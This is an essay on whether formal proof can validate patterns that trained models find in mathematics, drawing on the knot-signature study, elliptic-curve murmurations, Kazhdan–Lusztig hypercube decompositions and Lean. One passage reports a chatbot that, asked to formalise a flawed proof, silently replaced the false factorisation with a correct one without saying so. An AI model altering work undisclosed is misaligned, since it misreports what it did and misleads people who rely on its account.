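# Whether mathematical proof can validate a machine-found pattern that has no name in existing mathematics

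## What a proof checks, and how a pattern in a trained model becomes a theorem

Machine-learning systems can find regularities in mathematical data that mathematicians had not noticed. For example, a program trained on a large table of knots may learn to predict one property of a knot from several others, although no textbook connects them. A *pattern* here is a regularity that a trained model uses, whether or not anyone can say what it is.

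A pattern that fits a table of examples may not hold for every knot, and human intuition is a poor guide when the pattern is strange. Proof is a stricter test. It does not depend on who finds the claim plausible, or on whether a person or a machine came up with it. But every term in a theorem needs a fixed meaning, and a pattern in a trained model is recorded as a long list of numbers. Whether proof can validate a pattern that mathematics has no word for therefore depends on what a proof requires of the terms it uses.

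### Statements, proofs and what Lean tests

Mathematicians use the word "theorem" loosely for both a statement and its proof. The statement is a sentence such as "there are infinitely many primes", and the proof is the argument that establishes it. Anyone can write down a statement without a proof, and a false statement is as easy to write as a true one.

Definitions cannot go back forever, so each formal language starts from a few *primitive terms*, which it leaves undefined and governs only through axioms. In set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics, the primitive term is membership, the relation between a set and the things in it. Other terms are introduced by *explicit definition*, as shorthand for expressions in terms already available. For example, Leslie-Hurd's *Package natural-prime-def* defines a natural number p as prime when it is not 1 and every number that divides p is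 either 1 or p. In turn, n divides p when some natural number times n equals p. In any theorem about primes, a reader can replace "prime" with its definition, then do the same for "divides", which leaves a longer statement about multiplication. Logicians call this property eliminability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions* pairs it with conservativeness, the requirement that a definition not let us prove anything new about the old terms.

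A *proof checker* is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules. The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. Its main library, Mathlib, holds more than two million lines of human-reviewed definitions and theorems and covers most of undergraduate mathematics. Lean's core program, the kernel, tests whether a submitted proof follows from the axioms, definitions and theorems already in place. The kernel has had at least one soundness bug, a flaw that can let a false statement through, but for ordinary purposes it checks the steps of a proof far more reliably than a human referee does.

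The kernel does not check whether a statement means what its author intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem is that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's two lines of code give that name to the statement that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks right and compiles, meaning that Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

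This mistake does no harm, because no proof of a false statement will compile. The dangerous mistakes produce a true statement that isn't the intended one. Suppose the code had covered only positive numbers a, b and c that add up to less than ten. That statement is true and fairly easy to prove, and Lean would certify the proof although it has almost nothing to do with Fermat's problem. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guidelines for people who announce formal proofs, warns that it is easy to write a complicated statement, call it "TheRiemannHypothesis", and prove something else. For several famous problems, Mathlib supplies statements that its maintainers have checked. For anything outside the library, the guidelines require a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. Mismatches are common enough to matter. OpenAI released 722 machine-written mathematics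 papers in October 2026, and according to the Xena post, around 38 of them come with Lean code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never promised that it would.

A second gap lies between the formal proof and the written argument it is meant to check. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, with a wrong proof that relied on a false factorisation. They asked for the same argument in Lean. The code it returned compiled because the chatbot had substituted the correct factorisation without saying so. Lean had certified the theorem, but the written proof was still wrong.

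### From prediction to theorem

A trained network "finds" a pattern by learning to predict one quantity from others. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. A model learns to predict a polyhedron's number of faces from its number of vertices, number of edges, volume and surface area. Euler's formula gives the exact rule, faces = edges − vertices + 2, which doesn't use volume or surface area. A cube has 12 edges and 8 vertices, so it has 6 faces. In general, the researcher picks a kind of object z, some recorded features X(z) and a target quantity Y(z), and training produces a function f̂ for which f̂(X(z)) is usually close to Y(z).

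Davies and colleagues count a relationship as found when f̂ beats chance on samples not used in training. This standard is deliberately modest. It applies only to the distribution the samples came from, and a failure to beat chance does not rule out a relationship, since the true one may be too complicated for that model. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that high accuracy indicates a stable association in the observed data, not a universal theorem.

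Their knot study shows the remaining steps from pattern to theorem. In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same however one deforms the loop without cutting it. Some invariants come from algebra, including a whole number called the signature. Others come from geometry, because the space around most knots has a natural "hyperbolic" geometry in which one can measure volumes and lengths. Before the study, nobody had connected the signature to those measurements.

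The team first trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. On unseen knots, the network was right 78% of the time, against a baseline of 25%, and its predictions were never off by more than 2.

The team then *inspected the model* by measuring how strongly the network's error responded to small changes in each input, averaged over many knots. Three inputs stood out, all describing the shape of the geometry close to the knot: the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ, and a real number λ. A new network given only those three did as well as the original. Such inspection can add information. In a later experiment on a different problem, Zeng, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *PatternMiner*, gave two AI agents the same predictions from a trained model and asked each to write down a general rule. One agent was also given data on how the predictions changed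 when the researchers swapped pieces of the model's internal activity between examples. Its rule worked on 214 of 249 unseen pairs of examples, and the other agent's worked on 174.

Then somebody has to write a *conjecture*, and this is the step at which vocabulary enters. Up to this point the pattern could remain a set of weights and a list of sensitivities. A conjecture has to be a sentence. Davies and colleagues found that the three inputs did their work through one combination, the real part of λ/μ, and they gave it a name, the "natural slope". A simple linear model that used the slope alone again reached 78%. With the new term in hand they could write: there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

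|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂,

where σ is the signature and vol the volume. In words, the slope is roughly twice the signature, with an error that the volume limits.

The team chose which invariants to feed in, so the sensitivity scores could only point to quantities that already had names. The conjecture step added the requirement of a complete sentence. Sometimes the words for that sentence already exist. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes networks trained to recognise whether a tangled loop is really unknotted. Their confidence turned out to track the degree of the Jones polynomial, an invariant that knot theorists knew well.

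The next step was *counterexample search*. The conjecture was false, even though it agreed with several large datasets. The team's collection contained about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and a million random knots drawn with 80. The team disproved the conjecture by closing up braids to build knots of a special form, designed to break the inequality. Even a large sample is weak evidence for a conjecture when counterexamples are rare in it.

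The *revised statement* brought in one more of the inputs to which the network had been sensitive, the injectivity radius inj(K), which roughly measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes at its tightest place. There is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³.

They proved this. Neither the theorem nor its proof refers to the network, its accuracy or its weights, so the theorem does not depend on the model.

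In 2021 mathematicians carried out the steps from inspection onward by hand. PatternMiner gives nearly all of them to a language model, which generates data, trains and inspects small models, writes conjectures, looks for counterexamples, revises and attempts proofs. Zeng and colleagues ran it on five well-known problems in algebraic combinatorics and report new theorems on four, with human redirection at one decisive point. The search for counterexamples also ruled out a false pattern. One model suggested a rule for matching each negative item in a certain sum with a different positive item, but on new cases the rule gave different items the same partner. The team also reports that inspection sometimes yielded patterns that the system could not turn into a concise conjecture. This failure bears more directly on whether proof can validate an unnamed pattern, because those patterns were dropped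 before anyone could try to prove or refute them.

### Expressible, named, familiar

The natural explanation of what was missing in those cases is that the pattern could not be put in terms of existing mathematics, but that can mean at least three things.

A pattern is *expressible* if someone can write it out in the formal language, at whatever length. This condition is very easy to meet. Probably nobody has had a reason to think about the natural numbers with exactly eleven divisors that leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, yet "divides", addition and a little logic are enough to define them. The knot network is expressible too. It had three hidden layers of 300 units each, with 180,000 connections between those layers alone, but once the weights are fixed, its output is a very long formula built from sums, products and exponentials. The choice of formal language also matters little. *Reflections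 on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves that Lean and a standard extension of set theory agree on which sentences about natural numbers, and sets of natural numbers, are theorems.

A pattern is *named* if the mathematical literature or a formal library already contains a definition of it. The natural slope could have been expressed long before 2021, but it had no name until then. A concept can also be defined in the literature but missing from a formal library. Algebraic geometers have long worked with the cycle class map, which is used in the Hodge conjecture, but Mathlib had no definition of it in November 2026. Stating the conjecture in Lean, without proving it, took more than 10,000 lines on top of the library.

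Something is *familiar* if human mathematicians already understand it, or if it closely resembles something they understand. "Prime" is expressible, named and familiar. But something can have a name without being familiar. Mathlib's file on primes, which LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.Nat.Prime.Defs* reproduces, also defines a function called `minFacAux`, which helps find a number's smallest prime factor. It takes two numbers, n and k. It returns n if n is smaller than k², returns k if k divides n, and otherwise starts again with k + 2. Lean users can cite `minFacAux` by name in a proof, but most number theorists will never have heard of it.

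Lean requires only that a statement be expressible. A theorem about the numbers with eleven odd divisors of that sort would compile with a definition typed in just above it, and the kernel would treat it no differently from a theorem about primes. But a person caught the mistake in the Fermat example because they could read two lines of code and knew what those lines were supposed to mean. It is hard to see how anyone could do the same for a statement spelled out in 180,000 unexplained weights. If proof is to validate what a machine has found without help from human intuition, does the pattern have to be expressible, named, or familiar?

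## The case that proof certifies only what can already be named

Lean requires only that a pattern be expressible, but somebody still has to express it. This is the starting point of an argument that proof can validate only part of what a machine finds:

1. A proof establishes a statement.
2. Every term in a statement needs a fixed meaning, either as a primitive term or through a definition.
3. When the pattern comes from a trained model, people supply those terms.
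4. So the proof certifies only as much of the pattern as people could put into those terms.

Defenders of this argument accept the theorems as proved but object that a theorem may cover much less than the model used. They can therefore agree with *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), which uses the knot study to argue that a network's opacity can be irrelevant to whether a result is justified, because the proof does not rely on how anyone arrived at the conjecture.

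The polyhedra from the previous section show how this could happen. A model that always predicts the number of faces correctly has in effect found Euler's formula. Suppose the people who inspected it noticed only that solids with more vertices can have more faces, and then proved that a polyhedron with V vertices has at most 2V − 4 faces. A cube has 8 vertices, so the theorem allows it up to 12 faces. The model correctly predicts 6, but nobody could get that answer from the theorem. The *unexplained remainder* is the part of a model's predictive success that the proved theorem does not account for. It is zero for Euler's formula and large for the weaker theorem.

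A bolder version of the argument is that proof can validate only patterns that mathematicians have already named. The knot theorem is a good test of both versions because its history is unusually well documented.

### The knot theorem

Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, reviewed the knot study step by step to separate the network's work from the mathematicians'. The mathematicians first chose about twelve hyperbolic invariants as inputs. They chose the signature as the target partly because it is easy to calculate for large knots and partly because it is a whole number, so the network only had to pick from a short list. The network received each knot only as a row of numbers, with no indication that one was a volume and another a length.

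The sensitivity scores picked out μ and λ, which describe a torus, the surface of a doughnut, that closely surrounds the strand of the knot. The torus has a natural flat geometry, so one can cut it open and lay it out as a parallelogram. One side is the meridian, a loop that goes once around the strand, and the other is the longitude, a loop that runs once along the whole knot. The complex numbers μ and λ record these sides as steps in the plane, where a + bi means a step of a to the right and b upwards. By convention the longitude is horizontal, so λ is a real number.

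Davis points out that the network did not supply even the form of the relation between these numbers and the signature. DeepMind's *Exploring the beauty of pure mathematics in novel ways* (2021) credits the mathematician Marc Lackenby with discovering the missing quantity, the natural slope, using those scores as a guide.

Geometrically, the slope comes from a straight path that leaves the meridian at a right angle and continues until it meets the meridian again. This path covers one longitude minus some multiple s of the meridian, a total step of λ − sμ, and s is the slope. The step is at right angles to μ, so the real part of (λ − sμ)/μ is zero and s = Re(λ/μ). If μ = a + bi, then s = λa/(a² + b²). For example, if λ = 8 and μ = 1 + i, the slope is 8 × 1/(1 + 1) = 4. The signature is roughly half the slope, so the predicted signature for this knot is 2.

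The natural slope is already a problem for the bolder version of the argument, because it had no name before the study and the theorem is about it. Still, it was close to existing vocabulary, since anyone who had μ and λ could get it with one division.

The team first conjectured that a linear function of the volume limits the gap |2σ(K) − slope(K)| between twice the signature and the slope. To refute this, they built about 36,000 knots by joining the ends of bundles of strands called braids. Each braid had four, five or six strands and repeated one block of crossings up to ten times. Within the block, two neighbouring strands crossed each other at least three times in a row before the next pair did. Such heavy twisting tends to create very short loops in the surrounding space, which make the injectivity radius inj(K) small. The team eventually proved that the gap is at most c · vol(K) ·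 inj(K)⁻³ for a fixed constant c, so halving the injectivity radius makes the permitted gap eight times as large.

The team also proved a version closer to the first conjecture. It corrects the slope with extra terms for short loops that link the knot an odd number of times. After this correction, a linear function of the volume does bound the gap.

### What the inequality leaves unexplained

The theorem is much less precise than the network, whose predictions were never off by more than 2. The theorem does not give a value for c, but Davies and colleagues calculated from their data that c must be at least 0.23392 and thought it reasonable to conjecture that 0.3 is enough. With c = 0.3, the bound for a hypothetical knot with volume 20 and injectivity radius 0.5 is 0.3 × 20 × 8 = 48, so the signature lies within 24 of half the slope. Knot signatures are always even, which leaves about 24 possible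 values. *KAN* (2024), a later study of the same prediction problem, used only 14 possible output values, so the theorem would rule out almost nothing for a knot like this.

Davies and colleagues describe the relationship as tight in the regions where they calculated it. This is compatible with the example, because a bound can be nearly exact for the most extreme knot in a collection and very loose for an ordinary one.

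The theorem also contains no probabilities. It sets a limit for every hyperbolic knot, including enormous ones unlike any in the data, whereas the network's 78% accuracy was measured on one sample. The theorem is weaker than the network's predictions on ordinary knots, but it also holds for knots on which nobody tested the network, so it is not exactly part of what the network learned.

The evidence mostly suggests that the remainder is not there because people lacked the words for it. A linear model that used only the slope matched the network's accuracy, so the new term seems to have kept nearly all the predictive power. The loss came later, when the team moved from a good prediction to an inequality they could prove for every knot. Someone could state a sharper conjecture, which may be false, without any new definitions: for at least three quarters of hyperbolic knots with n crossings,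 once n is large, the signature is the even number nearest to half the slope.

Davies and colleagues go further and conclude that the slope captures all the information about the signature that the original network had extracted. Equal accuracy doesn't quite establish this, since two models can each get 78% of knots right without getting the same ones right. *KAN*, which introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), provides better evidence. In these networks, each connection carries a learned curve instead of a single weight. They can be very small, and one can often convert them into explicit formulas.

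| Predictor in *KAN* | Inputs | Correct on unseen knots |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 17 invariants | 81.6% |
| Small network | μ and λ | 78.2% |
| Natural slope | μ and λ | 83.1% |
| Most accurate machine-found formula | μ and λ | 84.0% |

The machine-found formula in the last row combines nested exponentials, sines and tangents with more than twenty fitted constants, and nobody has named it. It beats the slope by less than one percentage point, and its values follow the slope almost perfectly, with a squared correlation of 0.997. I would not read much into the difference, because the fitting method alone can shift the result by several points. The slope scored 78% in the 2021 study and 83.1% here.

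The gap between the first two rows is a better candidate for a real remainder. The same kind of network did 3.4 points better with all 17 invariants, so the others may carry a little information that μ and λ lack. Neither the theorem nor any of the models explains why every predictor in the table is wrong about at least 16% of knots.

*KAN* also complicates the phrase "the model's pattern". The 2021 network was most sensitive to the imaginary part of μ, but the later one depended mainly on the real part. The real part alone gave 65.0% accuracy, and the imaginary part alone gave 43.8%. The two models had similar accuracy but weighted the inputs differently, so there may be no single pattern, and therefore no definite fraction of it that the theorem captures.

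Other researchers have since searched for more relationships of this kind. *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) looked for correlations among pairs and larger groups of invariants. The most interesting ones were between individual invariants, which suggests that relationships among many invariants are uncommon or subtle. If they are subtle, some may still be undiscovered.

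### Murmurations of elliptic curves

In a second case from the same years, every term needed already existed. An elliptic curve is given by a certain kind of cubic equation, such as y² + y = x³ − x. Number theorists want to know how many solutions the equation has in fractions, which the curve's *rank* measures. The rank is 0 when there are finitely many solutions and a positive whole number when there are infinitely many. Nobody has a proven method for calculating the rank of every curve.

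Counting solutions "modulo p", which means keeping only remainders after division by a prime p, is one source of clues. For the equation above and p = 11, one solution is x = 7, y = 2, because 7³ − 7 = 336 and 2² + 2 = 6 both leave remainder 6. There are 16 such solutions, and the conventional extra point "at infinity" brings the count to 17. The number aₚ is p + 1 minus this count, so here a₁₁ = 12 − 17 = −5. Curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions modulo p, and so more negative values of aₚ.

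He, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Murmurations*, describe how machine learning led them to a new pattern in these numbers. They had trained a simple logistic regression classifier to predict a curve's rank from its aₚ values, and it distinguished rank 0 from rank 1 with a precision of 96.1%. This suggested that curves of different rank formed distinct clusters, and a natural next step was to find the centre of each cluster by averaging.

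The averages oscillate as p increases. One calculation covers the curves whose conductor, a standard measure of complexity, lies between 200 and 400, and groups together those with the same aₚ for every p. At p = 13, the average aₚ is 0.770 for even ranks and −2.263 for odd ranks. By p = 53, the signs have swapped, and the averages are −1.484 for even ranks and 1.505 for odd ranks. Plots for much larger conductors have peaks in the same places once the axis is rescaled, even though the plots have no curves in common. The discoverers called these waves murmurations.

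The definition of murmurations used only standard ingredients: the counts modulo p, the rank, the conductor and the average. Experts at a 2023 workshop remarked that someone could have spotted murmurations in data from the 1950s. Most of the models' predictive success also had a familiar explanation. When the researchers applied more elaborate tools, such as convolutional networks, the signal came mostly from Mestre–Nagao sums, which are well-known weighted sums of the aₚ that correlate strongly with rank. The researchers discovered murmurations by asking why the groups differed, and murmurations were not the main reason the predictions worked.

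Nina Zubrilina then proved a version of the pattern. According to *Variations on murmurations* (Martin, 2025), her theorem establishes the existence and some properties of murmurations for modular forms of squarefree level. Modular forms are highly symmetric functions, each with a whole number called its level, and a level is squarefree if no prime divides it twice. Every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form, but most modular forms do not come from elliptic curves.

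This difference makes the original observation hard to prove. *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025) explains that researchers can average over families of modular forms with trace formulas, which are identities that compute a sum over a whole family at once. Elliptic curves correspond only to forms with rational coefficients, and no comparable formula isolates these forms. Cowan's *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024) gives a result for elliptic curves, but it depends on unproved conjectures and orders the curves by height, the size of the numbers in their equations, instead of by conductor. As late as November 2026, *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (2026) reported that nobody had proved an explicit formula for the murmurations of elliptic curves.

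The pattern that the team found has been stated in words but not yet proved. Mathematicians have proved a closely related pattern, but they lack the technique to prove this one.

### Is this a limit of proof, or of the people who write the conjecture?

The premises do establish that a proof certifies the statement someone wrote without showing whether a better one was available. If researchers had stopped at "at most 2V − 4 faces", checking it in Lean would not have led them to Euler's formula. This limit of proof applies just as much to patterns that people find themselves.

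How much a theorem leaves out depends on whoever wrote the conjecture. In the knot case, the corrected slope has already reduced what is left out by bringing short loops into the statement, and it gave a better bound. The premise that people supply the terms describes how researchers have worked so far, but proof does not require it. The PatternMiner system of the previous section already leaves most of the conjecture-writing to a language model. One could also define a pattern by the network's own formula, which would put the whole pattern into a statement, though the statement might have other drawbacks. So the conclusion holds for any particular theorem, but it does not follow that some part of a pattern is permanently beyond proof.

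The argument would be much stronger with an example of a model that relies on something nobody can name. Neither of these cases could have provided one, because the inputs in both were quantities that already had names. The knot network could combine its dozen invariants in unfamiliar ways, and the slope was one such combination, but it had only those invariants to work with. Davies and colleagues note that the invariants do not fully determine a knot's hyperbolic geometry. If the signature depends partly on a feature of that geometry that nobody has defined, the network could have used the feature only to the extent that the invariants reflected it, and the rest would have shown up as wrong predictions. Similarly, the elliptic-curve classifier worked with weighted sums of the aₚ, which number theorists had studied for decades.

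*Narrowing the Gap between Combinatorial and Hyperbolic Knot Invariants via Deep Learning* (2022) has the same restriction, since its networks also predict one established invariant from another. A model with rawer inputs would be a better place to look. The other half of the 2021 study, on Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, came closer to this by giving a network whole graphs.

An earlier experiment fits the argument more closely. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) describes work from 2017 on a large collection of Calabi–Yau manifolds, the curled-up spaces of string theory, each of which can be recorded as a grid of small whole numbers. He treated the grids as images and trained a neural network to predict a geometric quantity from them, much as other networks label photographs. The network was soon at least 90 percent accurate, and he was surprised that it could predict so well without being taught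 any algebraic geometry. He and colleagues list this work among the cases where the pattern has been hard to turn into a precise conjecture.

The network was highly accurate, but there was no statement to prove. Mathematicians had long since defined the quantity it predicted, though, and beginning doctoral students learn to calculate it from the same grid by a laborious standard method. The network may have found an approximation to that calculation, so the lack of a conjecture is weak evidence that it had found anything mathematics could not name.

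## The reply that mathematicians can always define new terms

If He's Calabi–Yau network left mathematicians with nothing to prove, an obvious reply is that someone should have written a statement and defined the terms it needed. Mathematicians regularly define new terms, such as the natural slope of a knot. On this view, the lack of a name can never prevent mathematicians from proving a pattern.

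The reply is right about names. It is less clear that having a name gets anyone much closer to a theorem.

### Two requirements on a definition

Under the standard theory of definitions, a definition must be eliminable and conservative. The logician Patrick Suppes set out this theory in a 1957 textbook, Nuel Belnap later developed it, and Anil Gupta describes it in his encyclopedia article "Definitions".

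The term *square* is an example of eliminability. A natural number n is a square if m × m = n for some natural number m. Without the term, "the product of two squares is a square" becomes "for all natural numbers a and b, if m × m = a for some natural number m and k × k = b for some natural number k, then j × j = a × b for some natural number j". The longer sentence has the same proof, which is to take j = m × k.

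The definition "let r(n) be the natural number whose square is n" is not conservative. It implies that r(2) × r(2) = 2, and therefore that some natural number has the square 2. That conclusion is false, and it doesn't mention r. A definition can also fail by allowing more than one value. If b(n) is "the number greater than n", then b(1) is 2 and b(1) is also 3, so 2 = 3.

Before defining a function, a mathematician must prove that each input has exactly one value. A yes-or-no property such as "square" needs no such proof, because the new word only abbreviates a condition that was already meaningful. Any proof that uses the word can be rewritten without it by putting the condition in its place.

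Mathematicians can therefore name any pattern their language can already express, but a definition cannot make new patterns expressible. This limit does not matter for trained models, because a network with fixed weights is already a formula.

### The network as its own definition

Imagine a network trained to separate knots with a positive signature from all others. Its output is a single number, and a number above zero counts as a prediction that the signature is positive. One can then write:

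D(K) holds when the network's output on K is positive.

Written out in full, the condition is a very long inequality in which every weight appears as a constant. The author has to specify whether the arithmetic uses exact real numbers or a computer's rounded ones, but either choice gives a legitimate definition. The definition is eliminable, because one can always replace D with the inequality, and conservative, because D only abbreviates that inequality. One can also use D to conjecture that σ(K) > 0 for every hyperbolic knot K that satisfies D(K), and a proof of this would be an ordinary mathematical proof.

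So people can state a network's entire pattern without understanding any of it. If they also proved that the network's answer was right for every knot, positive or not, the theorem would account for all of the network's predictive success and leave an unexplained remainder of zero, although nobody would know why the network succeeded.

However, naming a pattern does not make a statement about it true. The 2021 knot network was wrong about 22% of unseen knots, so the claim that its predictions are always right is false. A better network could still fail outside its sample, as the first knot conjecture did.

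Mathematicians may also be unable to prove a true statement about D. If it concerns finitely many knots, a computer can in principle check them one by one. If it concerns infinitely many, a proof needs a general argument, and a list of 180,000 weights offers little to build one from. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar difficulty with long logical formulas built from "and", "or" and "not". It is easy to state that no assignment of true and false to a formula's variables satisfies it. For a typical formula of which this is true, researchers believe that even the shortest proof is exponentially long, and that no choice of definitions would shorten it much. A network with yes-or-no inputs can encode any such formula, so "the output of this network is never positive" can be just as hard to prove.

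D also explains nothing, because someone who asks why a particular knot has a positive signature learns only that a certain sum is greater than zero.

### Approximate models and exact theorems

The real gap between networks and theorems may be exactness. Training adjusts a model's weights until its errors are small, and nothing in particular makes it end at an exact rule.

In the polyhedra example, a model could learn a rule that is close to Euler's formula but false. Suppose it predicts the number of faces by calculating 0.99 × (edges − vertices) + 2 and rounding to the nearest whole number. For a cube this gives 0.99 × 4 + 2 = 5.96, which rounds to 6. The rule is correct for every polyhedron with up to 51 faces, so a dataset of small solids would not reveal the error. But a prism whose base has 100 sides has 300 edges, 200 vertices and 102 faces, and the model's answer is 101.

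Every term in this false rule is familiar, so vocabulary is not the problem. A person who saw the formula would probably guess that 0.99 should be 1. Nobody could make the same guess about 180,000 weights, because it is unclear which of them, if any, approximate something simpler.

Zeng and colleagues found a real example when they applied their PatternMiner system to Kronecker coefficients, whole numbers that mathematicians attach to triples of partitions. A partition of n is a way of writing n as a sum of positive whole numbers, so 2 + 1 + 1 is a partition of 4 with two distinct parts, 2 and 1. When one triple has at least four more distinct parts in total than another, it rarely has the smaller coefficient. The exceptions made up 0.44% of comparisons for n = 10 and 11, and 1.41% for n = 15. A student could learn the terms of this rule in a few minutes, but because the rule has exceptions,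 no one can prove that it always holds. In another of their five problems, the team found it hardest to turn a rule learned from finite data into a construction that works in every case.

Inexactness does not strictly rule out proof either, because a theorem can be about an approximation. The knot theorem, for example, is an inequality with a stated margin. One could also prove that the 0.99 rule is correct for every polyhedron with at most 51 faces. The natural proof shows that the rule differs from Euler's formula by less than one half. To bound the error, then, one already needs to know the exact relationship that the model approximates. This seems to me a more serious obstacle than naming, because defining D is easy, but getting from "nearly always right" to "always right within this margin" takes a mathematical idea.

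### The cost of doing without definitions

Even if definitions add no expressive power, they shorten mathematics, and Aksenov and colleagues try to measure by how much. They model a piece of mathematics as a string of primitive symbols, and a definition or theorem as a *macro*, a short name for a longer string.

The simplest case is counting. Someone who can only make strokes needs 999 of them to write 999. With names for ten and a hundred, they need 27 symbols: nine hundreds, nine tens and nine ones. The first theorem generalises this. If every power of ten has a name, the number of symbols needed grows only with the number of digits, so six names are enough to write every number up to a million in at most 54 symbols. Another theorem gives names to the squares instead. Four symbols are then enough for any number, because every natural number is the sum of at most four squares, but reaching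 a million this way takes about a thousand names.

Definitions help much less when the order of the symbols matters than they do in counting, where it doesn't. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 letters in a two-letter alphabet, and a short list of names can't shorten them all. A small set of definitions saves much only when the same structures recur. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the number of macros of each length grows no faster than a polynomial, some strings of every size shrink by at most a constant factor. They obtain a larger saving with a set of macros that grows exponentially.

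The team then measured the October 2025 version of Mathlib, which has about 464,000 entries. For each entry, they counted its references to other entries, replaced each reference with that entry's contents, and continued until only Lean's core library remained. The longest entry, a theorem in algebraic geometry, expanded to about 10¹⁰⁴ primitive terms, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Even the fact that zero is an infinitesimal, which takes eight tokens to write in Mathlib, expanded to 3.6 × 10³¹ terms.

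These numbers get so large because entries refer to other entries, up to about 300 layers deep, and each layer roughly doubles the expanded length. If every layer used the one below it twice, 300 layers would give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

The totals overstate the effect of removing definitions alone. They include proofs as well as statements, so they count the proof of every lemma again each time someone uses it. They also count a repeated part every time it appears, although a computer could store it once. Even so, eliminability guarantees only what is possible in principle, since nobody could read modern algebraic geometry in primitive terms.

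The same data show how unusual D would be as a definition. The median Mathlib entry takes roughly 50 to 120 tokens to write, and this barely changes with depth, because entries become very complex by building on other short entries. D would need more than 180,000 constants and would build on little beyond ordinary arithmetic. Its name would be short, but anyone proving something about it would immediately have to unfold the definition and work with all the weights.

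Aksenov and colleagues conclude that human mathematics is the small part of formal mathematics that compresses well. Mathlib contains what people chose to write down, so they can use it to show that human mathematics compresses well, but not that the rest of formal mathematics doesn't. For the second claim, they rely on the argument about logical formulas.

### Hypercube decompositions

The Kazhdan–Lusztig half of the 2021 study is the best example of a trained model leading people to a new definition. The model's inputs were whole graphs, not a short list of named quantities.

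The graphs come from permutations, which are orderings of a list such as 1234. Swapping two entries so that the larger comes first is a step up, as from 1234 to 2134. The *Bruhat interval* between a lower permutation u and a higher one w contains every permutation on an upward route from u to w. Drawing an edge for each upward step turns the interval into a graph. Each pair u and w also has a *Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial*, which carries information about symmetry and is laborious to calculate. For 1234 and 3412, the polynomial is 1 + q.

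In the 1980s, George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently proposed the *combinatorial invariance conjecture*. It predicts that the polynomial depends only on the shape of the graph, so the graph should determine the polynomial even without the labels that identify the permutations.

Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the polynomial from the unlabelled graph with reasonably high accuracy. They then experimented with the input and found that a particular subgraph, inspired by earlier mathematical work, gave much more accurate predictions. Next they asked which parts of the graphs influenced the network most. Each edge stands for a swap, and the influential parts contained more swaps involving the first or last item than expected, and fewer swaps of neighbouring items. This was surprising because the network's input did not include the labels that distinguish these swaps, and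 nobody can recover them from the unlabelled graph.

The observation led the mathematicians to a way of splitting an interval into two parts. One part is a hypercube, meaning the corners and edges of a square, cube or higher-dimensional equivalent. The other has the same shape as an interval for permutations of one fewer item. The term for this split, *hypercube decomposition*, was new, although "hypercube" and "interval" were existing terms.

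With this definition, the team proved that every Bruhat interval has a standard hypercube decomposition and that an explicit formula calculates the polynomial exactly from that decomposition, even though the network's predictions were not exact.

The theorem did not settle the conjecture, because finding the standard decomposition requires the labels. But an interval can have several hypercube decompositions, and tests suggested that the formula gives the right answer for all of them. If so, one could ignore the labels, find any hypercube decomposition in the bare graph and apply the formula. Davies and colleagues checked the formula on about three million intervals, which covered all permutations of up to seven items, and on more than 130,000 further intervals for eight and nine items. They found no exceptions and conjectured that the formula works for every hypercube decomposition.

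Other mathematicians took up the new term. *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (2026) calls the approach very promising and notes that earlier work had proved the conjecture for a class of "elementary" intervals. Other approaches also made progress on combinatorial invariance. *Flip Combinatorial Invariance and Weyl groups* (2025) proved it for permutation intervals of length up to 12, where length is the difference in the number of out-of-order pairs between the two permutations. According to Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *An interview with Christian Gaetz*, Gaetz, Grant Barkley and Thomas Lam proved in 2026 that the polynomial's coefficient of q depends only on simple combinatorial data.

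PatternMiner worked on length 13, the first open case. Its small models helped little. The two best rules classified 30 of 33 cases correctly, and both failed on a case the system had held back. The system then used algebra and earlier computations to prove that any failure at length 13 must involve permutations of 12 items and a coefficient of at least 126.

An unreleased OpenAI model has since proved the entire conjecture, in one of the manuscripts that the company published in October 2026. The proof supersedes the result on length 13 but leaves related questions open. If the formula works for every hypercube decomposition, combinatorial invariance follows, but there is no obvious argument in the other direction. In *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues*, Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026) study a stronger conjecture about *flipclasses*, which are sets of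 routes through an interval that small local changes can turn into each other. That conjecture was still open in November 2026.

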